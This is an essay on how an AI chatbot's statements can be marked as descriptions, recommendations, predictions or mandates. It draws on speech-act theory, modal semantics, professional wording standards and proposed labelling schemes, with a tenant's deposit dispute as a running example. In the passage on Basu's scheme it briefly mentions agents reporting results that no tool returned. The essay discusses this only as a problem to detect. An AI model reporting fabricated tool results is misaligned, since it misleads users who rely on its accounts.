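# Marking whether an AI model's statement is a description, a recommendation, a prediction or a mandate

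## The four kinds of statement and how language signals them

Marking a statement's kind means showing the reader whether it describes, recommends, predicts or mandates. The question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they produce all four kinds in fluent prose, often within one paragraph, and English uses many of the same words for each. The distinctions are much older than these models and come from the philosophy of speech acts, which studies what people do by saying something, and from the linguistics of modality, which studies words such as "must", "may" and "should".

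Take an invented case. A tenant moved out two weeks ago and the landlord is holding on to the deposit. The tenant goes to the website of a service that settles such disputes and asks its chatbot what to do. The answer has four sentences, each with a different claim type:

| Claim type | Definition | Sentence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | a statement of how things are or were | "Your landlord has kept the deposit to pay for repainting." |
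| Recommendation | a statement that some action is advisable, which the reader is free to reject | "It is worth writing to the landlord before you open a dispute." |
| Prediction | a statement of what will or would probably happen | "The landlord will probably pay once the letter arrives." |
| Mandate | a statement that someone with the authority to do so requires or forbids an action | "You must upload your tenancy agreement before we open a case." |

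A fifth sentence, "The landlord should return it within 30 days," could be read in three ways. It could state a mandate, if a statute sets a 30-day limit (the figure is invented for this example). It could be a prediction based on how long landlords usually take. It could also be a recommendation based on an opinion about what a decent landlord would do, though an odd one, since the landlord is not in the conversation. The difference matters to the tenant because a missed statutory deadline gives grounds for a claim on day 31, while a wrong prediction alone does not.

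### Force and direction of fit

In *How To Do Things With Words* (1962), J. L. Austin pointed out that "go" can be an order, a piece of advice or a plea, and that the word alone doesn't show which. Similarly, "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or a remark about the scenery. These uses differ in illocutionary force, which is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, advising or ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat, though its content stays the same. The tenant would have the same doubt about "You will upload the agreement by Friday".

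According to the encyclopedia, force is not a piece of unspoken content. If "You'll be more punctual" were short for "I predict that you'll be more punctual", the longer sentence would also have a force, presumably that of assertion, that needed spelling out. The unspoken part would then have to grow into "I assert that I predict that...", and so on without end. This matters for designing labels because it means that a prefix does not fix the force of what follows. It adds a further claim about how to take the sentence, and that claim can be wrong, as it is when a forecast has the word "rule" in front of it.

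In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle identified at least twelve ways in which the various forces differ. He based his classification mainly on the purpose of the act and its direction of fit, which is whether the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to match the words. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical, but they can go wrong in different ways. If the detective wrote "bacon" and the man in fact bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list. The shopper can't fix his mistake by editing his own list, because he was supposed to buy what was on it.

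Descriptions and predictions work like the detective's list. If the landlord kept the money for a broken window and not for repainting, the chatbot's description was false and a correction repairs it. Mandates work like the shopping list: if the tenant never uploads the agreement, rewriting the sentence repairs nothing. Searle calls statements with the detective's direction of fit representatives, and attempts to get the hearer to do something directives. (His other classes are commissives, such as promises; expressives, such as thanks; and declarations, such as "You're fired".)

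The four kinds of statement fall into two pairs. Descriptions and predictions differ in content, since a prediction has to be about the future. Recommendations and mandates differ in the speaker's standing. Searle observes that a general who asks a private to clean the room is probably giving an order, while a private who asks a general to do the same is making a suggestion or a request.

Recommendations fit this scheme less neatly than mandates do. Searle noticed that "advise" can introduce either a directive, as in "I advise you to leave", or a statement of fact, as in "Passengers are hereby advised that the train will be late". He concluded that advising someone can mean telling them that something relevant to their interests is the case, telling them to act, or both. "It is worth writing to the landlord" seems to do both. It makes a claim, which could be mistaken, about what would serve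 the tenant, and it encourages the tenant to act on that claim.

Whether that claim is mistaken depends partly on whose information counts. In *Deontic Modal Expressions*, Dowell (2025) describes a bettor at a racetrack who knows only that Blue Blazer has reliably been faster than Exploder, and who reasonably concludes that they ought to bet on Blue Blazer. A bystander who knows that someone has drugged Blue Blazer properly advises the opposite. Each "ought" is defensible given what its speaker knows. Like the bettor, a chatbot with no access to the lease lacks information that could change its advice.

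The two directions of fit reflect an older observation by David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that moral writers pass from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the step. The usual lesson is that no "ought" follows from "is" alone. For example, "the landlord has kept the deposit" and "landlords usually pay after a letter" do not together imply that the tenant should write a letter. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that the tenant wants the money more than the landlord's goodwill, and a tenant who needs a reference for the next flat may not. Similarly, the fact that a statute sets a deadline implies that the landlord ought to meet it only if we add the premise that people ought to obey the statute. Some philosophers doubt that facts and values can be separated so cleanly, as a later section discusses. But if Hume was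 right, every recommendation depends on a premise beyond the facts that support it, often a guess about what the reader wants.

### Why "should" and "must" do two jobs

The 30-day sentence is confusing because English uses the same words for what is likely and for what someone requires. Linguists separate the two uses. Epistemic modality is the use of words such as "must" or "should" to say what is probably or necessarily true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example "Given what we know about the weather, it might rain tomorrow". Deontic modality is the use of the same words to say what someone requires, advises or allows. Palmer (2001), in *Modal systems and modal verbs*, remarks that the two might seem to have little in common as ideas, yet English and many other languages use the same forms for both. "He may come tomorrow", "The book should be on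 the shelf" and "He must be in his office" can each be read as epistemic or deontic.

One sentence can change from one use to the other within a minute. In Dowell's example, a colleague is looking for a philosopher called Sobel, who is usually in his office on Tuesday afternoons. Someone guesses aloud that he is there. They knock, and he is not there, although these are his office hours. The same speaker can now repeat the same words as a complaint, meaning that Sobel's commitments to his students require him to be there.

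Angelika Kratzer (1977) argued in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* that "should" is a single word, rather than two words that look alike, as with "bank". The handbook chapter *Modality* (2011) reconstructs her argument from the sentence "John may watch TV", which could mean that John perhaps watches television or that he has permission to. The permission could come from his father's rules, his mother's, a dormitory's or a prison's, and each gives a different reading, so a dictionary that listed every meaning separately would never be finished. A speaker can also spell out the reading, as in "In view of his father's orders, John may watch TV". The added phrase does not sound redundant, as it would if "may" already contained that meaning. Kratzer concluded that "may" has one general meaning and that context supplies the rest. The same overlap of meanings appears in French, Italian,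 Malay, Cairene Arabic and Tamil, which supports her conclusion because an accident of vocabulary would be unlikely to recur in so many languages. However, the chapter cites later statistics suggesting that such overlap is less common than linguists first thought.

The formal version uses possible worlds, meaning ways things could be:

- "must *p*" is true in a world *w* if *p* holds in **every** world accessible from *w*;
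- "may *p*" is true in *w* if *p* holds in **at least one** world accessible from *w*.

For the epistemic use, the accessible worlds are those in which every fact known in *w* holds. For the deontic use, they are those in which everyone obeys the laws of *w*. The encyclopedia article *Modality and Language* explains that this simple version gives wrong results when a rule has been broken. Suppose a city bans double parking and fines offenders, and Robin has double-parked. "Robin must pay a fine" seems true. But in the worlds where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks, so nobody pays a fine for it, and the simple version makes the sentence false. Kratzer's repair starts from the worlds in which Robin has already done what Robin did and ranks them by how well they comply with the bylaws from there on. The sentence is true if Robin pays in all the best ones. Deposit disputes often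 raise the same problem, because many of the rules a tenant asks about concern what happens after somebody has broken another rule.

On this account, the 30-day sentence is missing a phrase such as "going by how long landlords usually take", "according to the tenancy statute", or "if the landlord is to act fairly". Each phrase changes what would make the sentence true. A tenant would check the first version against payment records, the second against the text of the statute, and the third by arguing about fairness. The uncertainty Austin described in "You'll be more punctual" is only about force, but "should" leaves some of the content uncertain as well. A writer can remove the uncertainty about content by adding the missing phrase, without any special label.

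Without the phrase, readers rely on context and guess what the speaker intends. In a chat, much of that context comes from the user's prompt, and users may be providing less of it. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Nearly all were directives in both years (97.7% and 98.4%), but the share that left the requested action implicit rose by 14.9 percentage points. Someone who pastes in a landlord's email without a question has not said whether they want a summary, a forecast or advice, so the prompt gives readers little help in telling which kind of statement the reply is.

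Grammar helps a little in telling the four kinds apart. "Might" is nearly always epistemic, although "You might try to put the key into this slot" is a suggestion. Verbs for events tend to push a modal toward the deontic reading. *Modality and Language* contrasts "He has to be in his office", which can be an inference or an obligation, with "He has to see his doctor this afternoon", which reads as an obligation. Likewise, "The landlord must return it within 30 days" reads as a requirement, but if "should" replaces "must", the sentence could also be a forecast.

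### Kind and strength

People often confuse what kind of statement a speaker is making with how strongly the speaker makes it. Verbs such as "suggest" and "insist" indicate only the strength. In Searle's analysis, suggesting that we go to the cinema and insisting that we go are the same kind of act at different strengths. A speaker can also suggest or insist that the answer is on page 16, and then both are statements of fact.

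A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a statement, such as "perhaps" or "it seems". Hedges are one kind of epistemic marker, a broader category that covers any expression of how sure the speaker is, including "certainly". Adding "probably" to a firm prediction makes it a weaker prediction. Similarly, "consider writing to the landlord" is softer advice than "write to the landlord", but it is still advice. Adding hedges is therefore not enough to show readers which claim type they are reading.

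Modal words vary in both force (possibility or necessity) and flavour (epistemic, deontic and so on), to use the terms in *Modality* (2011), which is one reason the two are easy to confuse. This "force" is unrelated to illocutionary force. Within the epistemic flavour, "should" is weaker than "must". *So-called epistemic should* (Copley, 2004) shows this with "Xander should be there, in fact, he must be", which sounds fine, while the reverse order sounds pointless. Within the deontic flavour, "ought to" is weaker than "have to", so "You ought to call your mother, but of course you don't have to" makes sense. A strong-looking word can also weaken a claim. To most people, "It must be raining" is less committed than "It is raining", because it suggests that the speaker is inferring the rain from evidence such as wet umbrellas. Similarly, a chatbot that says "The landlord must have received your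 letter" is making a less committed statement than one that says "The landlord has received your letter".

A mandate is better understood as a separate kind of statement than as the strongest form of recommendation. Searle and Daniel Vanderveken, whose later scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, treat strength and the use of authority as separate components of force. Šekrst and Karlić come close to merging the two when they tie the force of a directive to how binding it is on the person addressed. The tenant's case supports separating them, because a reader who judged by tone would misclassify both a strong recommendation and a polite mandate. "I strongly urge you to write today, before you do anything else" is about as forceful as advice gets, but a tenant who ignores it breaks no rule. "Please upload your tenancy agreement" is mild and polite, but it is a mandate if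 the service will not open a case without the document.

### Who can issue a mandate

The polite request differs from the urgent advice in having authority behind it. Austin imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom says "Go and pick up wood". The other can answer "I don't take orders from you", and the order then fails. Austin calls this a misfire, meaning that the speaker says the words but does not perform the act. The same words from a ship's captain are an order. Palmer's companion chapter *Modal systems* (2012) makes the same point about grammar, that deontic modality generally depends on some kind of authority, often the speaker's own. An order can work without legitimate authority (Searle mentions an armed robber, who relies on a gun rather than an official position), but a mandate as defined in the table needs someone entitled to require the action.

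Searle's example of an umpire shows that a statement's effect can depend on who makes it. "You are out" is a factual claim, and it is wrong if the runner was safe. But when the umpire says it and no appeal overturns it, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, whatever the facts. A spectator who shouts the same words only describes the play.

A chatbot usually reports mandates rather than issuing them. If a general-purpose assistant outputs "You must upload your tenancy agreement before the service opens a case", this is a reported mandate, a description of a rule that someone else has made. Reporting a mandate reverses its direction of fit. The tenant is meant to comply with an issued mandate, whereas a reported one is true or false, so the assistant's sentence is false if the service dropped its requirement last month. A correctly reported rule still binds the tenant, but only because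 the service made it. The words "must" and "have to" do not show whether a mandate is issued or reported, since speakers use "must" both to give commands and to pass them on. An opening phrase can show this, as in an example from *Modality and Language*, "According to the hospital regulations, visitors have to leave by six p.m.", where it marks the rule as reported and identifies the source to check.

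The exception is a chatbot that speaks for the organisation that deploys it. On the dispute service's own website, "You must upload your tenancy agreement before we open a case" can be the service's own requirement, issued through software much as it could be through a printed form. If the model made the requirement up, the sentence's status depends, in Austin's terms, on whether the service has given the chatbot standing to set requirements or only to repeat them. If the chatbot may only repeat them, the sentence is a false report worded exactly like an order, so the tenant cannot tell the difference from the wording. Even the service's chatbot can only report the 30-day limit, because a legislature would have made that rule.

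### Whether models assert anything

All this assumes that a model's output can have a force, which some philosophers deny. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that to assert something is to pass on knowledge in a cooperative exchange, that cooperation requires a disposition to take the other person's conversational goal properly into account, and that present models lack this disposition. Many others hold that chatbots do assert. Almotahari quotes one of their arguments, that an airport loudspeaker announcement should still count as an assertion when a computer makes it instead of an employee, because passengers learn the same thing in the same way. On the sceptical view, a model may be more like a reliable clock, which lets people learn the time without being told it. But someone who reads a clock still has to know its time zone, and someone who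 reads "should return it within 30 days" still has to know whether the sentence is based on a statute, a habit of landlords or a standard of fairness. Researchers who measure the effects of model outputs have assumed that outputs do have a force. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, classify outputs by the act they perform and separate that act from its effects in the world, which speech-act theorists call perlocutionary. A tenant who mistakes a chatbot's advice for a legal deadline, and gives up a good claim because of it, has suffered such an effect whether or not the chatbot asserted anything.

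## The case for labelling each statement by kind

Labels can preserve information that is otherwise lost when someone writes a sentence down. A housing adviser who writes "The landlord should return it within 30 days" knows which of the three readings is meant, but the tenant can't work it out by rereading the sentence. The same can happen with a chatbot, which may have retrieved the statute just before answering even though its text doesn't show this. One extra word would save the tenant, and everyone else who gets the same answer, from having to look up the law.

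Supporters can argue that labels make errors easier to challenge, because a label can itself be wrong. When a statement containing "should" has no label, the provider can always say it was only a forecast. If the same statement is labelled a mandate and no such rule exists, users can point to a definite mistake.

Accountability is also a reason to ask more of machines than of people. Journalists and experts can usually be identified and held to account for their mistakes through corrections, liability and reputation. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) points out that a chatbot's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly accountable for it, and that many people who receive it will never contest it. The paper concludes that the grounds for such a verdict should be open to challenge when the system gives it. The same reasoning applies to labelling statements by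 kind, since a tenant who mistakes advice for a rule has no reason to contest it.

Some users already want more marking than they get. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined custom prompts shared online and found that users copy instructions such as "cite reputable sources" from one another because chatbot interfaces offer no structured way to ask. But the requests it quotes are about sources, uncertainty and range of viewpoints, so they are evidence of demand for labels in general and only weak evidence of demand for labels that mark the type of claim.

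### Professions that have fixed their wording

Better support comes from professions in which confusing a suggestion with a requirement causes serious problems. Several of them have given a few words fixed meanings instead of relying on ordinary English.

In medicine, many panels that write clinical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating evidence and wording advice. A panel writes "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a weak one, which GRADE also calls conditional. Since everyday English hardly separates the two verbs, the GRADE working group spells out what each means for three groups of readers:

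| Reader | "We recommend" | "We suggest" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Most people in this situation would want this course of action, and only a small proportion would not. | The majority would want it, but many would not. |
| Clinicians | Most patients should receive it. | Different choices will suit different patients, and each needs help to reach a decision that fits their own values. |
| Policymakers | They can adopt it as policy in most situations. | Making policy will require substantial debate and the involvement of many stakeholders. |

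A panel using GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, separately from the strength of its recommendation. It can therefore strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence, for example when the patient may otherwise die. The separate rating is there to keep readers from taking "we recommend" to mean "the evidence is good". A recommendation is not a mandate, but GRADE allows health services to measure quality of care by adherence to strong recommendations, and for a doctor whose employer does this, "we recommend" may come close to a rule.

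Engineers who write internet standards do need a word for mandates, because programs from different companies have to work together. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined a small vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes those standards in documents called RFCs:

- MUST, REQUIRED or SHALL: an absolute requirement of the specification.
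- SHOULD or RECOMMENDED: there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but whoever does so must first understand and carefully weigh the full implications.
- MAY or OPTIONAL: the item is truly optional, and a program that includes it must still work with one that leaves it out.

Bradner's SHOULD is stronger than a recommendation as this report defines it, because an engineer who departs from it is expected to have a reason. Bradner noted that the force of these words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in, much as the force of Austin's order depended on who gave it.

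Bradner wrote that authors "often" capitalise the key words, which left readers unsure what a lower-case "must" meant. Twenty years later, Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, settled this by specifying that the words have their special meanings only in capitals and otherwise have their ordinary English meanings. OASIS, a consortium that publishes data standards under the same convention, explains it with a passage in which the lower-case "must" states only an intended effect, while each "MUST" is a requirement for conforming to the specification. A reader who didn't know the convention would probably take the capitals for emphasis.

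The internet standards do not support labelling everything, though. Bradner told authors to use the imperative key words sparingly, where programs could not otherwise work together or might do harm. Leiba added that a lot of text is normative without them, so a missing label does not show that a statement is not normative.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) comes closer to marking every sentence. Its advice to drafters assigns "shall" to requirements, the imperative to instructions, "should" to recommendations, "may" to permission and, generally, the present tense to information. The fuller rules it shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2004) define "should" to mean that one of several possibilities is particularly suitable, or that a course of action is preferred but not necessarily required. "Should not" discourages something without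 prohibiting it. The 2001 edition, which the Linux Foundation's *Definitions* quotes, also separates "may", for what is permitted, from "can", for what is possible. These rules remove much of the overlap that Kratzer found in everyday modal verbs, so "may" should never mean "perhaps" in a text that follows them. The list has no verb for predictions, which a technical standard seldom needs.

KAN (2015), a German commission on workplace safety standards, warned committees that a careless choice of verb creates unintended room for interpretation and leaves users of the standard uncertain.

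Even so, the conventions contradict one another. *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, written for IEEE's own standards, forbids "must" for mandatory requirements and reserves it for unavoidable situations. It allows "will" only in statements of fact. Internet standards, however, use "must" for absolute requirements. Readers cope because they know which kind of document they are reading, and IETF documents include a paragraph near the beginning that explains the key words. A chatbot's answer may draw on both kinds of document in consecutive sentences without any such explanation. This seems to me the best reason to prefer explicit labels to carefully chosen verbs, since a label could preserve the meaning that a verb loses outside its original document.

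US intelligence agencies use different categories. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets nine tradecraft rules for every analytic product. One, as listed in ODNI's *Objectivity*, is to properly distinguish the underlying intelligence information from the analysts' assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. In the tenant's case, the landlord's email would be information, "the landlord still has the money" an assumption, and "the landlord will probably pay" a judgement. The directive has no category for recommendations, presumably because analysts are supposed to inform policy and leave the choice to others.

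ICD 203 also shows the problem with requiring a label without defining it. The 2007 version told analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies struggled to apply the requirement and made distinctions inconsistently, including the one between confidence in a judgement and the likelihood of an event.

Writers on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have an informal custom similar to these rules. They open a post with its "epistemic status", such as "speculative, based on an afternoon's reading". This label covers the whole post and indicates how sure the author is and how much work went into it. It doesn't distinguish descriptions from recommendations, so a confident history of rent control and a confident plea to abolish it could have the same label.

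In medicine and technical standards, the choice of word reflects a decision that people with authority have already made. A guideline panel has agreed on how strongly to recommend a drug, or a committee has agreed that a feature is compulsory. When a chatbot reports a statute or its operator's rules, such a decision exists and a label can convey it. When a model generates its own advice, no panel has decided how strongly to recommend it. The professional precedents therefore support labelling mandates more strongly than labelling advice.

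### Labels for where a statement came from

Most schemes researchers have proposed for AI resemble the intelligence directive. They mark where a claim came from or how well supported it is, and few have a category for recommendations or mandates.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, is concerned with agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email search and sometimes report results that no tool returned. The system, called NabaOS, borrows its classes from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which sorted knowledge by its source, or *pramāṇa*:

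- *pratyakṣa*: the tool's output states the claim directly ("Alice sent you 3 emails");
- *anumāna*: the model inferred the claim from the output ("Alice seems worried about the deadline");
- *upamāna*: the claim rests on an analogy or comparison;
- *śabda*: the claim rests on the testimony of an outside source, such as a news site;
- *abhāva*: the claim is that something is absent ("no emails were found");
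- ungrounded: the claim has no evidence behind it.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the tool. It writes a receipt that records which tool ran, how many results came back and what the main facts were, and signs the receipt with a key that the model never receives.
2. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's number, with an instruction to tag each factual claim in its answer with a class and a receipt.
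3. A separate program checks the tags. For "3 emails" it compares the count with the receipt. For an inference it checks only that the premises exist, and for testimony only that the agent did fetch the source.
4. The user sees the answer with trust levels, which run from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

The signature makes it easy to catch an invented tool call. Separating observation from inference is harder because, as Basu acknowledges, it depends partly on the model tagging its own claims honestly. One of Basu's examples shows another limit. "Interest rates are expected to rise according to Reuters" is classed as testimony, and the program verifies it by confirming that the agent fetched a Reuters page. The class is correct, but it doesn't mark the claim as a prediction, and fetching the page is no evidence that rates will rise.

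A related error can occur inside the system, before a user sees any answer. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, observe that agent software commonly treats whatever a tool returns as an observation, even when the tool is another language model. In their example, an agent asks an "expert" tool to diagnose a patient's symptoms, and the tool returns "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin". This is a model's hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65, but the software records it as an observation and from then on lets the agent assert it without qualification. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term semantic laundering for cases like this, in which a weakly supported claim gains a strong status by passing through a trusted interface, although nothing has added support. Under their definitions, only new observations or independently validated rules of inference can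 add support.

They also argue that circular justification is inevitable in software that treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts all tool results as observations, and lets model-generated claims influence which claims the agent may assert. Suppose an agent generates a claim and sends it to the expert tool, which is also a model. The software counts the tool's reply as an observation and uses it to help decide whether the agent may assert the original claim, so one model's output is used to justify another's. A better expert model does not help, because its reply still isn't based on any observation.

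The proposed remedy is to give every tool a type. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, such as language models, produce propositions that can never count as observations, however they arrive. The argument is sound given its conditions, but the types may be hard to distinguish in practice. For instance, a database query counts as an observer even if a language model wrote the records.

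The pneumonia example also mixes a description ("pneumonia") with a recommendation ("prescribe amoxicillin"), and typing the tool would not separate them. Typing it as a generator marks both as weakly supported. That suits the diagnosis, which an X-ray could strengthen, but an X-ray that confirmed pneumonia would not make amoxicillin right for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. In another of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples, one model outputs "Task X should be prioritized", a second model agrees, and the software marks the claim "validated". They object that the process included no observation. If Hume was right, observations alone would not have been enough either, because the conclusion also needs a premise about what the priorities are for.

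*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking sources earlier, in the training data. The model would estimate how probable statements are without pursuing goals. Before training, a process would turn every source into one of two kinds of record. Factual syntax is for direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named agent said something, with the source, venue and date. For example, when the Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the record asserts only that the FAQ stated this in 2025. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis for the model to assess, presumably with a negligible probability. The separation is meant to make the model treat people's expressed goals as evidence to explain rather than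 adopt them.

Predictions fit this scheme well. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement whose truth value is still unknown. Recommendations and mandates have no syntax of their own, because a valid statement has to be true or false of the world. Bengio and colleagues class "Red is the best color" as invalid until someone rewrites it as a fact about who prefers red. If we rewrite the tenant's answer in the same way, the 30-day limit becomes "The statute states that landlords must return deposits within 30 days". This is a clear improvement, because it reports the mandate with its source. But "It is worth writing to the landlord" becomes "An adviser wrote in 2026 that it is worth writing to the landlord", which reports an opinion without advising the tenant what to do. That loss matters less in a system designed to predict than in one designed to advise. Bengio and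 colleagues have so far specified what the rewriting process must achieve, but have not supplied an algorithm for it.

### Labels for how well supported a statement is

Other schemes grade the support for a claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) specifies a record that would accompany each output so that a reviewer could inspect its basis. The record contains scores for qualities such as evidence, coherence and freshness, each with a status of measured, heuristic, synthesized or unavailable. An unavailable score must appear as a blank with a reason, never as zero, because a zero would look like a real measurement. The status is easy to misread because it describes only how the system obtained the score. A word-overlap score, for example, can be "measured" even when the source contradicts the claim.

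A set of rules then turns the scores into one of six labels, and the first rule that matches applies. The label is SPECULATIVE if the evidence score is below 0.05, CONTESTED if coherence is below 0.40 while evidence is at least 0.20, and OUTDATED if freshness is below 0.30. STABLE requires high scores on four measures, including at least 0.60 for evidence. The remaining claims are labelled PROBABLE or UNCERTAIN. None of the rules depends on the kind of statement, so a deadline and a piece of advice with the same scores get the same label. For the tenant, STABLE on "You must upload your tenancy agreement" would mean that the system found good, recent support for the sentence, but would not show that the tenant has to comply.

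Ozturk and Aydiner describe a property they call authority fidelity, which comes close to the difference between advice and mandates. A system lacks it if, among other things, its output is presented as a decision when it should only support one. But this property does not correspond to a field that labels each sentence. They propose testing part of it by checking whether the system limits its answers when evidence is missing or conflicting, but they report no completed results. They leave the rest to documentation about how an organisation uses the system.

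Jülich's proposal has three statuses: licensed assertion, licensed denial and Undetermined. They show whether the system is entitled to assert or deny a claim, not whether the claim is true. The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert that an object exists without a construction that produces it. By analogy, a chatbot that speaks on high-stakes public matters would need a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest.

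Jülich illustrates this with a fictional cabinet secretary suspected of leasing oil reserves cheaply in return for money. The declared standard for serious corruption includes a material benefit, which means at least $500,000. Suppose that the evidence places the payment between a lower and an upper bound. Then:

- if lower bound ≥ $500,000, the condition is met;
- if upper bound < $500,000, the condition is not met;
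- otherwise, the condition is undetermined.

Early records put the payment between $300,000 and $800,000, so it could fall on either side of the $500,000 threshold. They also don't show that the payment bought the leases, so the chatbot has to return "Undetermined" and give the reasons. Even "It is likely that the secretary was corrupt" would break the rule, because readers can mistake a hedged verdict for a firm one. Later, a congressional committee finds that the payments bought favourable terms, and new records narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000. Every condition is now met, so the chatbot may assert serious corruption. A citizen who accepts all the evidence can still ask who set the threshold at $500,000 and why.

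Jülich also explains why two statuses would not be enough. A system that answered yes or no in every case, with a valid certificate each time, would be a procedure for deciding every such question with proof. No such procedure is available for many public questions. Without a third status, a system must issue some verdicts without grounds, treat a failure to prove something as a disproof, or exclude the hard cases.

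The scheme could handle the 30-day limit well, because the certificate would cite the statute and the evidence that it covers this tenancy, and the tenant could challenge either. It fits advice badly, though Jülich designed it for categorical claims and not for everyday advice. Nobody has declared a standard for when a letter is worth writing, so the chatbot would probably have to return Undetermined. That would suggest an open question of fact, when the tenant had asked for a judgement about their own interests.

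One scheme does start from recommendations. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, ask over what range of circumstances a recommendation holds up, on the grounds that there is often no correct answer to check it against. Their procedure gives a model a choice between two options and then varies the question. For the tenant, the options might be to write to the landlord first or to open a dispute at once. The variations below are mine, but the four tests are theirs:

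| Test | Change to the question | Category if the recommendation changes at this test |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None; ask the same question again several times. | No Warrant |
| T1 | Something irrelevant, such as the order of the two options. | No Warrant |
| T2 | A more specific case: the landlord has already ignored two letters. | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | A broader or related case: the dispute is with a letting agent over fees. | Basic Warrant |

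A recommendation that passes all four tests gets Strong Warrant. "Write first" would probably get Conditional Warrant, since a landlord who has ignored two letters may well ignore a third. That label could help the tenant by showing that the advice depends on details they haven't mentioned. In Vardi and Sedoc's experiments, people tended to agree with each other more about recommendations in higher categories.

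The certificate records how consistent the model is, so a model that was wrong in the same way every time could still earn Strong Warrant. The scheme also doesn't pick out recommendations from ordinary prose, because it starts with a question that already asks for a choice. It doesn't separate advice from mandates either. If we asked whether to upload the tenancy agreement or leave it out, a model might recommend uploading it in all four tests, and the service's rule would then have the same label as very robust advice.

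### The tenant's answer under one scheme

Basu's classes come with the most complete procedure for tagging individual sentences, which makes them a fair choice for a trial. Suppose that the dispute service's chatbot has called three tools. One returned the tenant's case file, with an email in which the landlord confirms keeping the deposit to pay for repainting. Another returned the service's rules, and a third returned the outcomes of similar disputes. The tags would probably be:

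| Sentence | Claim type | Basu's class |
|---|---|---|
| "Your landlord has kept the deposit to pay for repainting." | Description | Direct tool output |
| "It is worth writing to the landlord before you open a dispute." | Recommendation | Inference |
| "The landlord will probably pay once the letter arrives." | Prediction | Inference |
| "You must upload your tenancy agreement before we open a case." | Mandate | Direct tool output |

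The tags usefully show the tenant that the first and last sentences match documents on file and that the middle two are the model's own conclusions. But they sort four kinds of statement into only two classes. The description and the mandate share a class, although the tenant has to act only on the mandate. The recommendation and the prediction also share a class, although only the prediction will turn out true or false when the landlord replies. A tenant who sees "inference" beside the recommendation may take it for an uncertain fact, when it would be more useful to know that they are free to reject it.

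The tags help somewhat more with the ambiguous fifth sentence, "The landlord should return it within 30 days". If the model derived the figure from past cases, the tag would be "inference", which suggests a prediction. If the figure came from a web page, the tag would be "testimony" and the tenant could open the page. But the tag would be the same whether the page contained a statute or a charity's opinion about good practice.

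To close these gaps, a label would need separate fields for the claim's type and its source, plus details specific to that type. The label for the upload sentence might read "mandate; set by this service; applies before a case opens". The label for the advice would need to include the aim it serves, for example "recommendation; assumes that you want the money more than a good reference". The model would have to guess that aim unless the tenant had stated it, but the tenant could correct the guess after seeing it in the label.

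## The case for careful wording without labels

The label suggested for the tenant's advice, "recommendation; assumes that you want the money more than a good reference", is twelve words long, the same length as the advice. A writer who can state the assumption in a label could state it in the advice instead: "If you want the money more than a good reference, write to the landlord before you open a dispute." The tenant gets the same information without having to learn a labelling scheme.

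People who prefer careful wording can argue that most labels are unnecessary, because English already has simple ways to show what kind of statement something is and how strong it is. Even the troublesome 30-day sentence can be rewritten as "The tenancy statute gives the landlord 30 days to return it." This is only three words longer than the original, and few readers would take it for a forecast.

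Context also helps show what kind of statement a sentence is. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* gives the example "I think the corgi splooted" (lay flat with its back legs stretched out). "I think" weakens the answer if someone asked which dog splooted, but if they asked which dog *you think* splooted, the same words report an opinion and aren't weak at all. Similarly, if the tenant had asked what the law requires, they would hardly take "The landlord should return it within 30 days" as a forecast. But the tenant asked only what to do, which leaves the meaning less clear.

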